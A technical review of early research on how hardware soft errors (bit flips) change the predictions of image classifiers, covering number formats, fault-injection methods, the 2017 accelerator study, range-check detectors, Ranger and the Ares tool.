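# How soft errors change the predictions of neural-network classifiers: the early studies and their open questions

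## Soft errors, number formats and fault injection

A soft error is a temporary hardware fault in which a bit changes from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, without damage to the chip. The usual cause is a particle of natural radiation. Writing the correct value back removes the error. Many bit flips have no visible effect. Some crash a program, and others leave it running with a wrong result that nobody notices.

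Between about 2017 and 2020, a few studies measured how such flips affect image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. This mattered in practice because developers of self-driving cars were using these networks to recognise what was on the road. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated fault that made a network classify a truck as a bird. A car that made this mistake might not brake.

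### Causes, rates and protection

At ground level, the radiation comes mainly from cosmic rays and the chip's own packaging. Cosmic rays hit the atmosphere and produce showers of secondary particles, including high-energy neutrons. The packaging can contain traces of uranium and thorium, which emit alpha particles as they decay. In 1979, Timothy May and Murray Woods traced a run of random errors in an Intel memory chip to these alpha particles. In either case, a particle strike leaves a track of electric charge in the silicon. If a memory cell collects more than a certain amount, called the critical charge, its bit flips.

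A radiation strike may do nothing, briefly disturb a circuit, change a stored state, or permanently damage the device, according to Chatterjee (2020) in *From MOSFETs to FinFETs*. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) list fluctuations in voltage and temperature as causes of soft errors besides radiation, and they expect the problem to worsen as transistors shrink and run at lower voltages.

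A physically damaged memory cell can have a "stuck-at" fault, which makes it read 1 (or 0) whatever is written to it. A bit flip from a soft error lasts only until the next write. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) uses this distinction to divide hardware faults into permanent and transient. In a neural network, though, a transient fault can persist, because the numbers learned in training are written to memory once and then read for every image. If a particle flips a bit in one of them, the error affects every prediction until someone reloads the network. If the particle hit a multiplier instead, it would spoil one calculation for one image. The term "static fault" covers any fault that persists in a memory cell, whether or not the cell is damaged.

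Engineers count failures in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one expected failure in a billion hours of operation. Li and colleagues cite ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, as requiring fewer than 10 FIT from the whole chip that runs a self-driving car's network. At 10 FIT, one car would have a failure about every 11,400 years of operation, and a million cars on the road at once would have one about every hundred hours. To estimate the rate for one part of a chip, Li and colleagues multiply the raw rate of flips per megabit by the number of megabits and by the probability that a flip harms the output. The raw rate comes from physical measurements and the size from the chip's design. The probability of harm depends on the network, and nobody had good figures for it.

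Many servers protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which adds a few check bits to each stored word. When the memory reads the word, it recomputes the check bits, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bit has flipped. The common kind of ECC corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. But ECC protects only stored words. If a bit flips during a multiplication, the memory computes valid check bits for the wrong product and stores it, so ECC does not detect the error. Designers can protect arithmetic by building three copies of a circuit and taking a majority vote, but Li and colleagues consider this very hard to do within the cost and time limits of a self-driving car.

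### What a classifier computes, and where its numbers sit

The classifiers in the early studies are mostly convolutional neural networks. Such a network is a chain of layers that uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are learned in training and stay the same for every image. The network computes activations separately for each image and passes them from layer to layer.

In a convolutional layer, the network slides a small grid of weights across the image, or across the activations of the layer before. At each position it multiplies every weight by the value underneath and adds up the products:

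sum = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

These multiply-and-add operations make up most of the computation. A function called ReLU then replaces each negative sum with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Pooling layers keep the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and drop the rest. Some networks also have normalisation layers, which adjust each activation according to the ones around it. Towards the end, networks usually have a few fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The network outputs a ranked list of classes, such as truck, bus and trailer, usually with a confidence score for each.

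Several of the early studies used AlexNet, a 2012 network that has five convolutional and three fully connected layers and assigns each input to one of 1,000 classes. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) report in *Terminal Brain Damage* that it has 61,100,840 parameters, nearly all of them weights.

Some of these steps can erase an error. ReLU sets negative wrong values to zero, and pooling drops those that are smaller than a neighbour, but large positive ones pass through both.

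Many of these networks run on accelerators, chips built around multiply-and-add circuits. The weights are stored in main memory, outside the accelerator. The accelerator copies the weights it will use next, along with the current activations, into an on-chip buffer. The buffer feeds an array of processing elements, each with a multiplier, an adder and often a small memory. Inside each processing element, latches hold the operands and the running sum between steps. The arithmetic circuits and their latches form the datapath.

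How far a bit flip spreads depends on where it occurs. The circuit reads a value in a datapath latch once, so a flip there enters one sum. A buffer lets the chip read the same value repeatedly without fetching it again. A convolutional weight, for instance, applies at many positions in the image, so a flip in its buffered copy can affect the sum at each of them. A flip in main memory affects all of those sums too, and affects them again for the next image. Li and colleagues separated datapath faults from buffer faults in their experiments for this reason.

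### How one flip changes a number

How much damage a flip does also depends on which bit it hits, and that depends on how the chip writes numbers. Most of the early networks used 32-bit floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, and 23 give the mantissa, the digits of the number after a leading 1. The hardware stores the exponent with 127 added, so that it never has to store a negative one:

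value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^(stored exponent − 127)

Hong and colleagues use 0.15625 as their example. It equals 1.25 × 2⁻³, so the stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping one bit at a time gives very different results:

| Bit flipped | Stored exponent | New value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 124 | 0.15625 |
| lowest mantissa bit | 124 | about 0.156250015 |
| highest mantissa bit | 124 | 0.21875 |
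| sign bit | 124 | −0.15625 |
| lowest exponent bit | 125 | 0.3125 |
| second-highest exponent bit | 60 | about 8.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| highest exponent bit | 252 | 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, about 5.3 × 10³⁷ |

The lowest mantissa bit is worth 2⁻²⁶ here, so flipping it is unlikely to affect any classifier's predictions. Flipping the highest mantissa bit or the sign bit still leaves a number of ordinary size. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit brings the value very close to zero, which effectively deletes it. Only flipping the highest exponent bit makes the number extremely large.

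The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude. The numbers in a trained network cluster around zero, so in nearly every weight, flipping this bit to 1 multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸. The result is worse for magnitudes from 1 up to 2, because the stored exponent becomes 255, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number". In numbers of magnitude 2 or more, the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks them almost to zero.

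Shorter formats limit how much a bit flip can increase a value. Half precision has 16 bits, with five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa. If the highest exponent bit of 0.15625 flips in this format, the result is 10,240. That is still far too large, but a later layer might conceivably absorb the error.

Fixed-point formats have no exponent. The designer decides in advance how many bits represent the whole-number part and how many the fraction, so each bit has a fixed value. Take a 16-bit format with one sign bit, five whole-number bits and ten fraction bits. The highest whole-number bit is worth 16, so flipping it turns 0.15625 into 16.15625. The sign bit is worth −32 in two's complement, the usual encoding, so flipping it gives −31.84375. If a 32-bit format uses the 16 extra bits for the fraction, the largest change a flip can cause stays the same, but if it uses them for whole numbers,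 the highest whole-number bit is worth 1,048,576. A format's range therefore matters more than its length. Li and colleagues found large differences between formats when they measured the effect on predictions.

### Fault injection

Natural soft errors are too rare to study by waiting for them, so researchers cause faults deliberately, a method called fault injection. They run the network once without a fault, run it again on the same input while flipping one or more bits during the run, and compare the outputs. The fault model specifies where faults strike, how many bits they change and how long they last. Two studies with different fault models can reach different conclusions about the same network.

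Testing every bit is rarely possible. AlexNet's parameters in 32-bit form contain about 1.96 billion bits, even before counting activations or test images. Most studies therefore take a random sample, which gives a good estimate of the average error rate but is a poor way to find rare, dangerous bits. If 30 out of 3,000 random flips change the prediction, the estimated rate is 1%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or nearly two million of AlexNet's bits.

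Researchers inject faults at several levels, from the network's own code down to the physical chip. Injection is easiest in the network software, where tools such as PyTorchFI and TensorFI change a weight or an activation without modelling the chip underneath. This method is fast and inexpensive, and it gives the experimenter complete control over the fault. Ruospo and colleagues rate its realism as low, however, because a real fault may strike something that the software doesn't represent. Li and colleagues partly closed this gap by matching each line of a software simulator to the hardware that would execute it and injecting faults accordingly.

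Faults can also be injected one level down, in the instructions of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large networks. NVBitFI, for example, intercepts a program while it runs on a real GPU and flips a bit in one of the registers, the small stores that instructions read from and write to. Some registers hold memory addresses instead of the network's numbers, so a flip can make the program access the wrong part of memory. Software that corrupts only weights and activations does not reproduce such errors. Chai and colleagues regard instruction-level injection as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

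Circuit simulation models the hardware in more detail. The researcher takes the chip's design, often a register-transfer description that specifies its registers and the logic between them, and simulates it step by step with a fault in a chosen place. The results can be close to the behaviour of the finished chip, but the simulation is slow. Ruospo and colleagues describe a network with only seven layers that needs about 25 minutes for a single prediction. At that rate, 3,000 injections would take 52 days on one simulator. The researcher also needs the chip's design, which GPU makers seldom publish.

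The most realistic way to inject faults is to run the chip in a particle beam, usually of neutrons, which delivers in hours as many particles as the chip would naturally receive in years. This causes real faults, in control circuits as well as in memory. But beam time is expensive, the radiation can ruin the chip, and the experimenter cannot control where or when a particle strikes. It is often hard to tell afterwards which fault caused which wrong answer. Beams have also produced errors across whole blocks of memory, which an injector that flips single bits would never produce.

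At any of these levels, a fault is masked if the output is the same as in the clean run. If the output is wrong and the system gives no warning, the result is silent data corruption (SDC). Otherwise, the program crashes or the system detects an error that it cannot repair. SDC worries safety engineers most, because a crash at least lets the rest of the car detect that something has failed.

An error is harder to define for a classifier than for a payroll program. Suppose a flip lowers the network's confidence in "truck" from 91% to 90%. A bit-by-bit comparison would count this as corruption even though the prediction is still "truck", and Li and colleagues rejected such comparisons as misleading. Accuracy over many images is also hard to interpret. Ruospo and colleagues ask whether a classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 88% because of a fault has failed or only become slightly worse.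 Each study used its own test for failure, so a fault counted as "masked" in one might have counted as SDC in another.

### The belief that networks tolerate damage

A soft error can multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸, which is very different from the changes that neural networks were known to tolerate. Many engineers had expected most faults to be harmless, because a network spreads its computation over many units and usually has more than it needs. As evidence, Hong and colleagues point to pruning, which sets a large share of the weights to zero, and to experiments that add slight noise to the weights. Accuracy typically declines gradually in both.

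Doubts about built-in tolerance are older than deep learning. In the 1990s, some researchers looked for ways to train perceptrons, small networks of fully connected layers, to tolerate more faults. In *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, first submitted in 1997, Piuri (2001) objected that these methods assumed small errors, an assumption that often fails in digital hardware. Piuri trained perceptrons of various sizes to sort patterns into six classes, then corrupted either a single connection or the output of a whole neuron. A faulty connection had a very small effect, but a faulty neuron caused surprisingly many wrong classifications. Retraining the damaged network removed nearly all of the error from faulty connections but left a good deal of the error from faulty neurons. Piuri concluded that neural networks are not intrinsically fault tolerant.

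By contrast, in *A Defect-Tolerant Accelerator for Emerging High-Performance Applications* (2012), Olivier Temam inserted permanent defects into individual transistors of a circuit for a small perceptron and found that the algorithm's fault tolerance carried over to the hardware. That tolerance did not extend to every larger design. In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018), Zhang, Gu and colleagues tested a large grid of multiply-and-add units like the one in Google's Tensor Processing Unit and found that accuracy dropped at fault rates as low as 0.006%.

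The perceptron results could not show what a soft error would do to a network like AlexNet, partly because of its size. More weights might mean more redundancy, but they also mean more bits to hit and more layers for an error to pass through. The neurons inside Piuri's networks used a sigmoid that flattens out at −1 and +1, so a correctly working neuron could not pass on a huge value even if it received one, whereas ReLU has no upper limit. Retraining helps with a permanent defect but not with an unpredictable bit flip during a prediction. In modern accelerators, one processing element also does the work of many neurons in turn, so one hardware fault no longer corresponds to one faulty neuron. As far as Li and colleagues knew in 2017, nobody had yet traced soft errors from the hardware through a deep network to its predictions.

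## The 2017 study of faults in arithmetic units and on-chip buffers

Li and colleagues traced soft errors from the hardware to the prediction by simulating four image classifiers running on an accelerator. They varied the network, the number format, the flipped bit and the layer.

### Networks, formats and faults

All four networks were well known and came with published weights, so other researchers could repeat the experiments.

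| Network | Classes | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Local response normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 10 | 3 | 2 | none |
| AlexNet | 1,000 | 5 | 3 | in the first two layers |
| CaffeNet | 1,000 | 5 | 3 | in the first two layers |
| NiN | 1,000 | 12 | none | none |

ConvNet classifies small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. The other three networks classify photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. CaffeNet is a variant of AlexNet that performs a few steps in a different order, and NiN is short for "Network in Network". All four networks use ReLU and pooling, but only AlexNet and CaffeNet have normalisation layers, which use local response normalisation.

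The study covers six number formats. Three are floating point: double precision with 64 bits, single precision with 32 and half precision with 16. The other three are fixed point, and each has a sign bit. One 32-bit format has 21 whole-number bits and 10 fraction bits, the other has 5 and 26, and the 16-bit format has 5 and 10. Li and colleagues tried more than one split because chip designers had not published theirs. If a result is too large for a fixed-point format, the simulator replaces it with the largest number the format can hold.

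The researchers looked at nine published accelerator designs, which all have the same basic processing element, so the results for datapath faults apply to all of them. The buffers differ between designs, and the researchers studied only those of one chip, MIT's Eyeriss. They injected 3,000 random faults into each latch and 3,000 into each type of buffer, one per run.

The 2017 study left out faults in the logic gates between latches, because earlier measurements had found gates much less sensitive to particles than storage. It also left out faults in control circuits, because the host processor does most of the scheduling in these systems, and faults in the host processor itself, main memory and the buses. Its failure rates therefore describe only part of a system, and it has no data on weights that are corrupted in main memory and stay wrong for every later image. Its probabilities count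 only faults that hit a value the program later uses, so they exclude flips in idle latches.

### Four definitions of a wrong answer

Having rejected bit-by-bit comparison of outputs, Li and colleagues defined four kinds of silent data corruption:

- **SDC-1:** the top-ranked class differs from the top-ranked class of the clean run.
- **SDC-5:** the top-ranked class is not among the top five of the clean run.
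- **SDC-10%:** the confidence score of the top-ranked class differs by more than 10% from the clean run.
- **SDC-20%:** the same, with a threshold of 20%.

Suppose the clean run ranks "truck" first and "trailer" third. A fault that moves "trailer" to first place causes an SDC-1 but not an SDC-5. A fault that moves "bird" to first place causes both if "bird" was not in the original top five. Faulty outputs are compared with the network's own clean output, not the true label, so a fault that corrects a mistake also counts as an SDC.

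In the three ImageNet networks, the definitions gave nearly the same rates. (NiN outputs no confidence scores, so only the first two apply to it.) When a fault changed the top class, the new one usually came from outside the original top five, and the confidence score usually moved by more than 20%. This means that most harmful faults scrambled the output. If they had only tipped close decisions between first and second place, SDC-5 would have been much rarer than SDC-1.

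ConvNet behaved differently from the other networks. SDC-5 was rare because ConvNet has only ten classes, so a wrong answer is usually still in the top five. The two confidence measures gave high rates because the scores of a ten-class network react more strongly to small errors. Li and colleagues used SDC-1 for the rest of their analysis, so "SDC" below means SDC-1 when it refers to their results.

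### Number format and bit position

In AlexNet, 7.19% of datapath faults changed the prediction when the numbers had 21 integer bits, compared with 0.38% in single-precision floating point. The 32-bit format with 5 integer bits had the lowest rate, about 1/240 of the highest, or roughly 0.03%.

The two 32-bit fixed-point formats differ only in their number of fraction bits, which is 10 in one and 26 in the other. Bit 30, counting from 0 at the right-hand end, is the highest whole-number bit in both. Flipping it changes the value by 2²⁰ (1,048,576) with 10 fraction bits and by 2⁴ (16) with 26. When Li and colleagues flipped bit 30 in CaffeNet, the prediction changed in 26.65% of cases with 10 fraction bits and 0.22% with 26. In both formats, only the whole-number bits were vulnerable.

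The 2017 study advises designers to choose a format with just enough range for the network. The advice is sound, but the format with 5 whole-number bits probably has too little, since it can only hold numbers from −32 to just under 32. In error-free runs, the values in AlexNet's first layer went from −691.8 to 662.5, and NiN's reached 1,388.9, which would need 11 whole-number bits. The format therefore clips correct values along with faulty ones. The SDC rate doesn't measure how much accuracy this loses, because it compares a faulty run with an error-free run of the same network. Some of the 240-fold improvement may have come from using a format with too little range.

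In floating point, nearly all the harm came from the high exponent bits. Flips in the mantissa and the sign bit did almost nothing. The direction of the flip mattered as well, with 0 to 1 more dangerous than 1 to 0. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, give the reason in a few lines of algebra. Number the exponent bits from 0, starting with the lowest, and call the flipped bit p. Then

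0 → 1: new value = old value × 2^(2^p)

1 → 0: new value = old value ÷ 2^(2^p)

Division can only pull a number towards zero, so the error is never larger than the number itself. Multiplication has no such limit.

Later experiments found the same pattern. Ko and colleagues corrupted one bit position at a time in a small language model that used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits as single precision. Sign and mantissa flips made no significant difference until about one in 100,000 of those bits was wrong, but with exponent flips they saw failures at rates as low as one in a trillion. They report similar trends in other models. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025), a study of flips in learned parameters, the most destructive flip was again the top exponent bit going from 0 to 1. That bit was initially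 0 in more than 99.9% of the parameters.

The shorter exponent of half precision lowered the SDC rate of some networks more than others. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues, lists the original results beside later estimates for newer networks. NiN's SDC rate fell from 1.62% in single precision to 0.28% in half precision, while AlexNet's fell only from 0.38% to 0.32%.

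### From the faulty layer to the output

Most errors in AlexNet never got as far as the last layer. Li and colleagues injected faults into its convolutional layers in half precision and compared the activations in the last layer, bit by bit, with those from a clean run. When the fault was in the first layer, 19.38% of the comparisons showed a difference. For the fifth layer, the figure was 1.63%. They attribute the losses to ReLU and pooling, which they say masked 84.36% of faults on average. (The five rates they print average about 8%, which would put the masked share nearer 92%. Either way it is a large majority.)

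A protection scheme that runs every computation twice and compares each value would flag many errors that would have disappeared anyway. Even among the errors that reached the last layer, only about 5.5% changed the ranking of the classes.

The early layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet had the lowest SDC rates, even though an early fault has more layers in which to spread and so is more likely to alter values in the last one. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of the wrong values matters more than their number, and they credit local response normalisation with limiting that size in the first two layers.

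In this step, the network divides each activation by a number that grows with the activation's own square and the squares of the activations at the same position in neighbouring channels. They describe this as averaging a faulty value with its correct neighbours, but strictly it is a division. A huge value increases its own divisor, so with AlexNet's usual settings, an activation of one million comes out as a single-digit number. The network divides the correct neighbours by a similar number, which reduces them almost to zero, but no enormous value reaches the next layer.

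To observe the effect, Li and colleagues injected faults into the first layer in double precision, the format that allows the most extreme values. After every layer they measured the distance between the faulty activations and the correct ones. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, this distance fell sharply between the first layer and the second. In ConvNet and NiN, which have no normalisation, it stayed roughly level, as did the SDC rates across their convolutional layers. The networks also differ in other ways, and nobody repeated the test on AlexNet without normalisation, but the drop occurs where normalisation would be expected to cause it.

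The SDC rate in AlexNet and CaffeNet rose after the normalised layers, where fault-free values are smaller. In AlexNet's eighth and last layer, these values lie between −5.5 and 15.8, so an error of 100 that would not stand out among first-layer values is far outside the normal range. Fully connected layers were even more sensitive, because one wrong activation immediately affects the whole next layer and few or no layers remain to absorb the error before the network ranks the classes.

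### Reuse in the buffers

The results so far concern latches. When a fault occurs in a buffer, the chip can reuse the wrong value many times. Eyeriss is designed to reuse data because fetching it takes more energy than multiplying it. Each processing element has its own filter memory for weights, image registers for input values and partial-sum registers for running totals. A larger global buffer, shared by the whole array, holds the activations that pass from one layer to the next.

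*Eyeriss* (Chen et al., 2017) describes how a processing element keeps a row of weights in place while different input values stream past. If a particle flips a bit in one of those weights, every product that uses it is wrong until the chip loads a new weight. The image and partial-sum registers hold their contents more briefly. According to Li and colleagues, a wrong value in the image registers affects a single row of the output, and one in the partial-sum registers affects only the next addition.

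The real Eyeriss chip was several generations old in 2017, so they scaled it from a 65-nanometre process to a 16-nanometre one. The scaled version had eight times as many processing elements (1,344 instead of 168) and a global buffer eight times as large (784 kilobytes instead of 98). They used the 16-bit fixed-point format because Eyeriss does. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the probability that a fault causes an SDC, and the second is the resulting failure rate in FIT.

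| Buffer | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global buffer | 69.70% / 87.47 | 0.16% / 0.20 | 0.07% / 0.09 | 0.03% / 0.04 |
| Filter memory | 66.37% / 62.74 | 3.17% / 3.00 | 2.87% / 2.71 | 4.13% / 3.90 |
| Image registers | 70.90% / 3.57 | 0.00% / 0.00 | 0.00% / 0.00 | 0.00% / 0.00 |
| Partial-sum registers | 27.98% / 2.82 | 0.06% / 0.006 | 0.17% / 0.02 | 0.00% / 0.00 |

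In the three large networks, faults in the filter memory were the most likely to change the prediction. In AlexNet, such a fault was about 20 times as likely to do so as a fault in the global buffer, probably because a wrong weight corrupts sums at many positions in the picture, while a wrong activation in the global buffer corrupts only the sums around one spot.

Some of these probabilities are based on very few events. NiN's 0.03% for the global buffer corresponds to one changed prediction in 3,000 injections, and the true rate could plausibly be six times higher. The ranking of the buffers is more reliable than the exact figures.

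Faults are so likely to change ConvNet's predictions that they complicate the findings on bit position. Only six of the format's 16 bits are sign or whole-number bits. If the injector chose bits evenly, those six received 37.5% of the faults. Yet nearly 70% of faults in the global buffer changed the prediction, so many of the harmful flips must have been in the fraction, where no bit is worth more than a half. An error of a half is large in ConvNet, whose first-layer values lie between about −1.5 and 1.4. Whether an error is large depends on the network's normal values, and errors that would not change AlexNet's prediction can change that of a small network with ten classes and no normalisation.

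### Failure rates and the automotive limit

To turn probabilities into failure rates, Li and colleagues added up the contributions of all the components:

FIT = Σ (raw rate × size × SDC probability)

The 2017 study used a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit. The researchers extrapolated this rate to 16 nanometres from another group's measurement at 28 nanometres, after correcting a mistake in the measurement that the other group acknowledged.

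ConvNet's global buffer shows how the formula works. Its 784 kilobytes are 6.125 megabits. At 20.49 FIT per megabit, it would suffer about 125.5 bit flips per billion hours, and 69.7% of them would change the prediction:

6.125 × 20.49 × 0.697 ≈ 87.5 FIT

The same calculation for the filter memory matches the published rate only if the unit is changed from kilobytes to kilobits. Li and colleagues give the size of each filter memory as 3.52 kilobytes. With 1,344 memories of that size, ConvNet's rate would be about 503 FIT, eight times the published 62.74. With 3.52 kilobits each, it would be 62.8. The chip's specification supports kilobits, because Chen et al. describe a filter memory of 224 16-bit words, or 3,584 bits. The "KB" therefore appears to be a labelling error that does not affect the published failure rates.

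The datapath contributes much less than the buffers. Its rates range from 0.002 FIT, for AlexNet and NiN with 5 integer bits, to 2.45 FIT, for ConvNet with 21 integer bits. In NiN with the 16-bit format, the filter memories have nearly 1,000 times the failure rate of the datapath. They contain far more bits than the datapath's latches, and a fault in them spreads further.

In a car, the limit for the whole chip is 10 FIT. Li and colleagues (2025) specify that this limit applies to ASIL D, the strictest safety level in the ISO 26262 standard. For the next two levels, C and B, Texas Instruments (2020) lists a limit of 100 FIT. ConvNet's four buffers total about 157 FIT, which is above both limits.

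Li and colleagues conclude that Eyeriss can exceed the standard's limit of 10 FIT by orders of magnitude without protection. Their table shows it exceeding the limit only for ConvNet, by a factor of about 16. ConvNet sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, so a car would be unlikely to rely on it. For the larger networks, the buffers total 3.2 FIT for AlexNet, 2.8 for CaffeNet and 3.9 for NiN. These figures are still uncomfortable because the accelerator is a small part of the chip and can't use the whole 10 FIT allowance. In single precision, which a designer might prefer for accuracy, the total for Eyeriss was 8.55 FIT.

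### Range checks as a test of the explanation

If a few high bits cause most of the failures, a designer can protect those and leave the rest. Li and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this in the datapath latches, using three existing designs of hardened latch. The smallest takes up 15% more area than an ordinary latch and cuts its failure rate by a factor of 6.3. The largest keeps three copies, takes up 3.5 times the area and cuts the rate by a factor of a million. By giving the stronger designs to the bits that cause more failures, they could reduce AlexNet's datapath failure rate 100-fold for about 20% more latch area in half precision and about 25% more in 16-bit fixed point.

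The study also proposes a program that watches for out-of-range values, based on the idea that large deviations cause the harm. In AlexNet with half precision, 80% of the erroneous values behind SDCs lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with only 9.67% of the erroneous values that did no harm. Such a program should therefore catch most of the dangerous faults.

The detector first needs a learning phase, in which an engineer runs the fault-free network on representative images, records the smallest and largest value in each layer, and widens each range by 10% to reduce false alarms. In use, the host processor checks each layer's activations against that layer's range while they are in the global buffer. The accelerator computes the next layer during this check, so it doesn't have to stop.

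Li and colleagues tested the detector with 180,000 faults. They report a precision of 97.84% and a recall of 92.08% in their introduction, but 90.21% and 92.5% in their evaluation section, which describes the experiment. The evaluation figures, which Li and colleagues repeated in 2025, are the better ones to use.

Recall has its usual meaning here: the detector caught 92.5% of the faults that caused an SDC. Precision does not. Normally it is the share of alarms that are genuine. In this study it is

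precision = 1 − (harmless faults that raised an alarm ÷ all faults injected)

A value of 90.21% means that harmless faults set off the detector in 9.79% of all runs. If 1% of faults were harmful, the detector would catch a harmful fault in 0.925% of runs and raise a false alarm in 9.79%, so only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine. That might be tolerable if an alarm only makes the car process the image again, but readers would expect far fewer false alarms from "90% precision".

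The choice of test cases also favoured the detector. The tests excluded ConvNet and both formats with 5 whole-number bits, because faults there seldom produce conspicuous values. The high recall therefore supports the explanation only for large networks in wide formats. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in narrow formats the remaining harmful errors are hard to distinguish from normal values.

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) later applied the standard measures to AlexNet and two deeper networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, in single precision. For faults in activations, out-of-range values identified at least 99% of SDCs, and between 82% and 98% of the alarms, depending on the network, were actual SDCs. The number format probably explains part of the improvement, since a dangerous flip in single precision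 tends to produce an extremely large value, which is easy to detect. No mantissa flip caused an SDC, but sign flips sometimes did, so the harmful bits are not quite confined to the exponent.

### Ranger

A detector can show only that large values and wrong predictions occur together. A stronger test is to reduce the large values and see whether the predictions recover. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman did this with a tool called Ranger, described in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020). Two of the three had worked on the 2017 study.

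Ranger estimates each layer's normal range from a sample of the training images. During use, it replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit, which is not meant to recover the correct value. In one example, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With Ranger, the network produced 156.91°, which is still wrong but close enough for driving.

Ranger limits the outputs of pooling steps as well as ReLU steps. Suppose the activations after one ReLU never exceed 10, and a fault in the next pooling step turns a 2 into 1,026. Pooling only selects existing values, so its correct output can't exceed 10 either. Ranger therefore applies the same limit after pooling and reduces the 1,026 to 10 before the next convolution. If it checked only the ReLU steps, the error would spread through that convolution to many activations, and the limit at the next ReLU might be 1,000,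 which would barely reduce them.

The checks reduced the average SDC rate of six classifiers from 14.92% to 0.44%. For two networks that steer a car, an SDC meant a steering angle that was off by more than a set number of degrees, and the average rate fell from 23.76% to 2.49%. The checks did not reduce accuracy in the absence of faults, and they added about 0.5% to the computation. When Chen and colleagues flipped two to five bits at once, the checks reduced the SDC rate of the classifiers they tested from 47.55% to 0.87%.

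Almost all the predictions recovered after Ranger trimmed the corrupted values, even though the trimmed values were still wrong. This is good evidence that the size of the corrupted values causes the harm. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing out-of-range values with random ones from inside the range. Across 1,000 faults, some of the wrong labels changed, but the accuracy was the same as with Ranger.

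The starting SDC rates call for some caution and are less informative than the relative improvement. A rate of 14.92% is about 40 times what Li and colleagues measured for AlexNet in single precision. The main experiments used 32-bit fixed point, and a further test used a 16-bit format with 14 whole-number bits, in which most flips produce a large change. Each network was also tested on only ten images, all of which it had classified correctly beforehand.

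Chen and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 detector for comparison. Their version covered 99.5% of SDCs but added 74.48% to the computation, and they put its false-positive rate at over 30%. The original publication gave no overhead, so the 74.48% figure comes from their reconstruction, which may have been slower than the asynchronous design Li and colleagues intended.

It is less clear what should replace an out-of-range value. When Chen and colleagues set such values to zero, VGG16 gave wrong answers for three of five inputs. Geissler and colleagues found that zero often worked better than Ranger's maximum, especially when the fault was in a weight and had corrupted many activations at once. The two results are compatible because the studies differed in whether uncorrupted values could exceed the limits. In Chen's study they occasionally did, in 5 of 50,000 cases for VGG16, and zeroing them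 destroyed information that the network needed. Geissler and colleagues had verified that no clean test image exceeded the limits, so zeroing affected only corrupted values.

Ranger can't remove harmful errors that are not large. One of the steering networks, Nvidia's Dave, converts its result to an angle with an arctangent, so a small error just before that step can turn the wheel a long way. Ranger reduced Dave's SDC rate only from 20.42% to 7.35%. After Chen and colleagues retrained the network to output degrees directly, fewer errors remained with Ranger in place. They also injected no faults into the last fully connected layer, because restricting its values had not helped. That layer's values are the class scores, and an error can give the wrong class the highest score without pushing that score out of its normal range.

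## Ares: accuracy as errors accumulate in stored weights and activations

Li and colleagues flipped one bit per run and did not corrupt the weights in main memory. A year later, in *Ares* (2018), Reagen, Gupta and colleagues at Harvard corrupted many stored weights or activations at once and measured how accuracy fell as the error rate rose.

Reagen and colleagues wanted to know how unreliable memory could become before a neural network's accuracy suffered. Conventional computers need memory with fault rates of around 10⁻¹⁵, which takes energy and chip area to achieve. If a network could tolerate far more errors, a designer could lower the supply voltage or use denser, less reliable memory.

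### How Ares works

Ares injects faults at the level of the network software. An experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the trained network in floating point on the test set and record its normal classification error.
2. Quantise the network, which means rewriting its numbers in a shorter fixed-point format, and check that the error has not risen.
3. Choose which numbers to corrupt and set a bit error rate, the probability that any given stored bit flips.
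4. Pick bits at random, all equally likely, and flip them.
5. Run the whole test set again and record the new classification error.
6. Repeat with new random patterns and with other error rates.

The numbers in step 3 can be weights, activations or hidden states. Hidden states are values that a recurrent network carries from one piece of a sequence to the next. Ares corrupts weights before the run starts. Activations and hidden states don't exist until the network has an input, so Ares flips their bits during the run. This slows the run by a factor of 3.5 at most. Some tools that inject faults into a GPU program's instructions slow parts of it by up to 488 times, which is too slow for testing many patterns at many rates.

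Ares plots classification error against bit error rate. Unlike the SDC rates in the 2017 study, classification error is measured against the true labels, so a fault that corrects a wrong prediction lowers the error.

### Static faults as a stand-in for soft errors

Reagen and colleagues studied static faults, such as those in memory cells that were manufactured weak or have worn out. They considered these faults "a superset of transient faults" and expected the results to give a lower bound on a network's fault tolerance. If a network tolerates an error that affects every image, it should also tolerate the same error when it occurs only some of the time.

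Persistent faults are a good stand-in for soft errors in stored weights, because those errors also persist. In later experiments on soft errors, Geissler and colleagues kept each set of weight faults for 1,000 test images but drew new activation faults for every image, because the next image overwrites the old activations.

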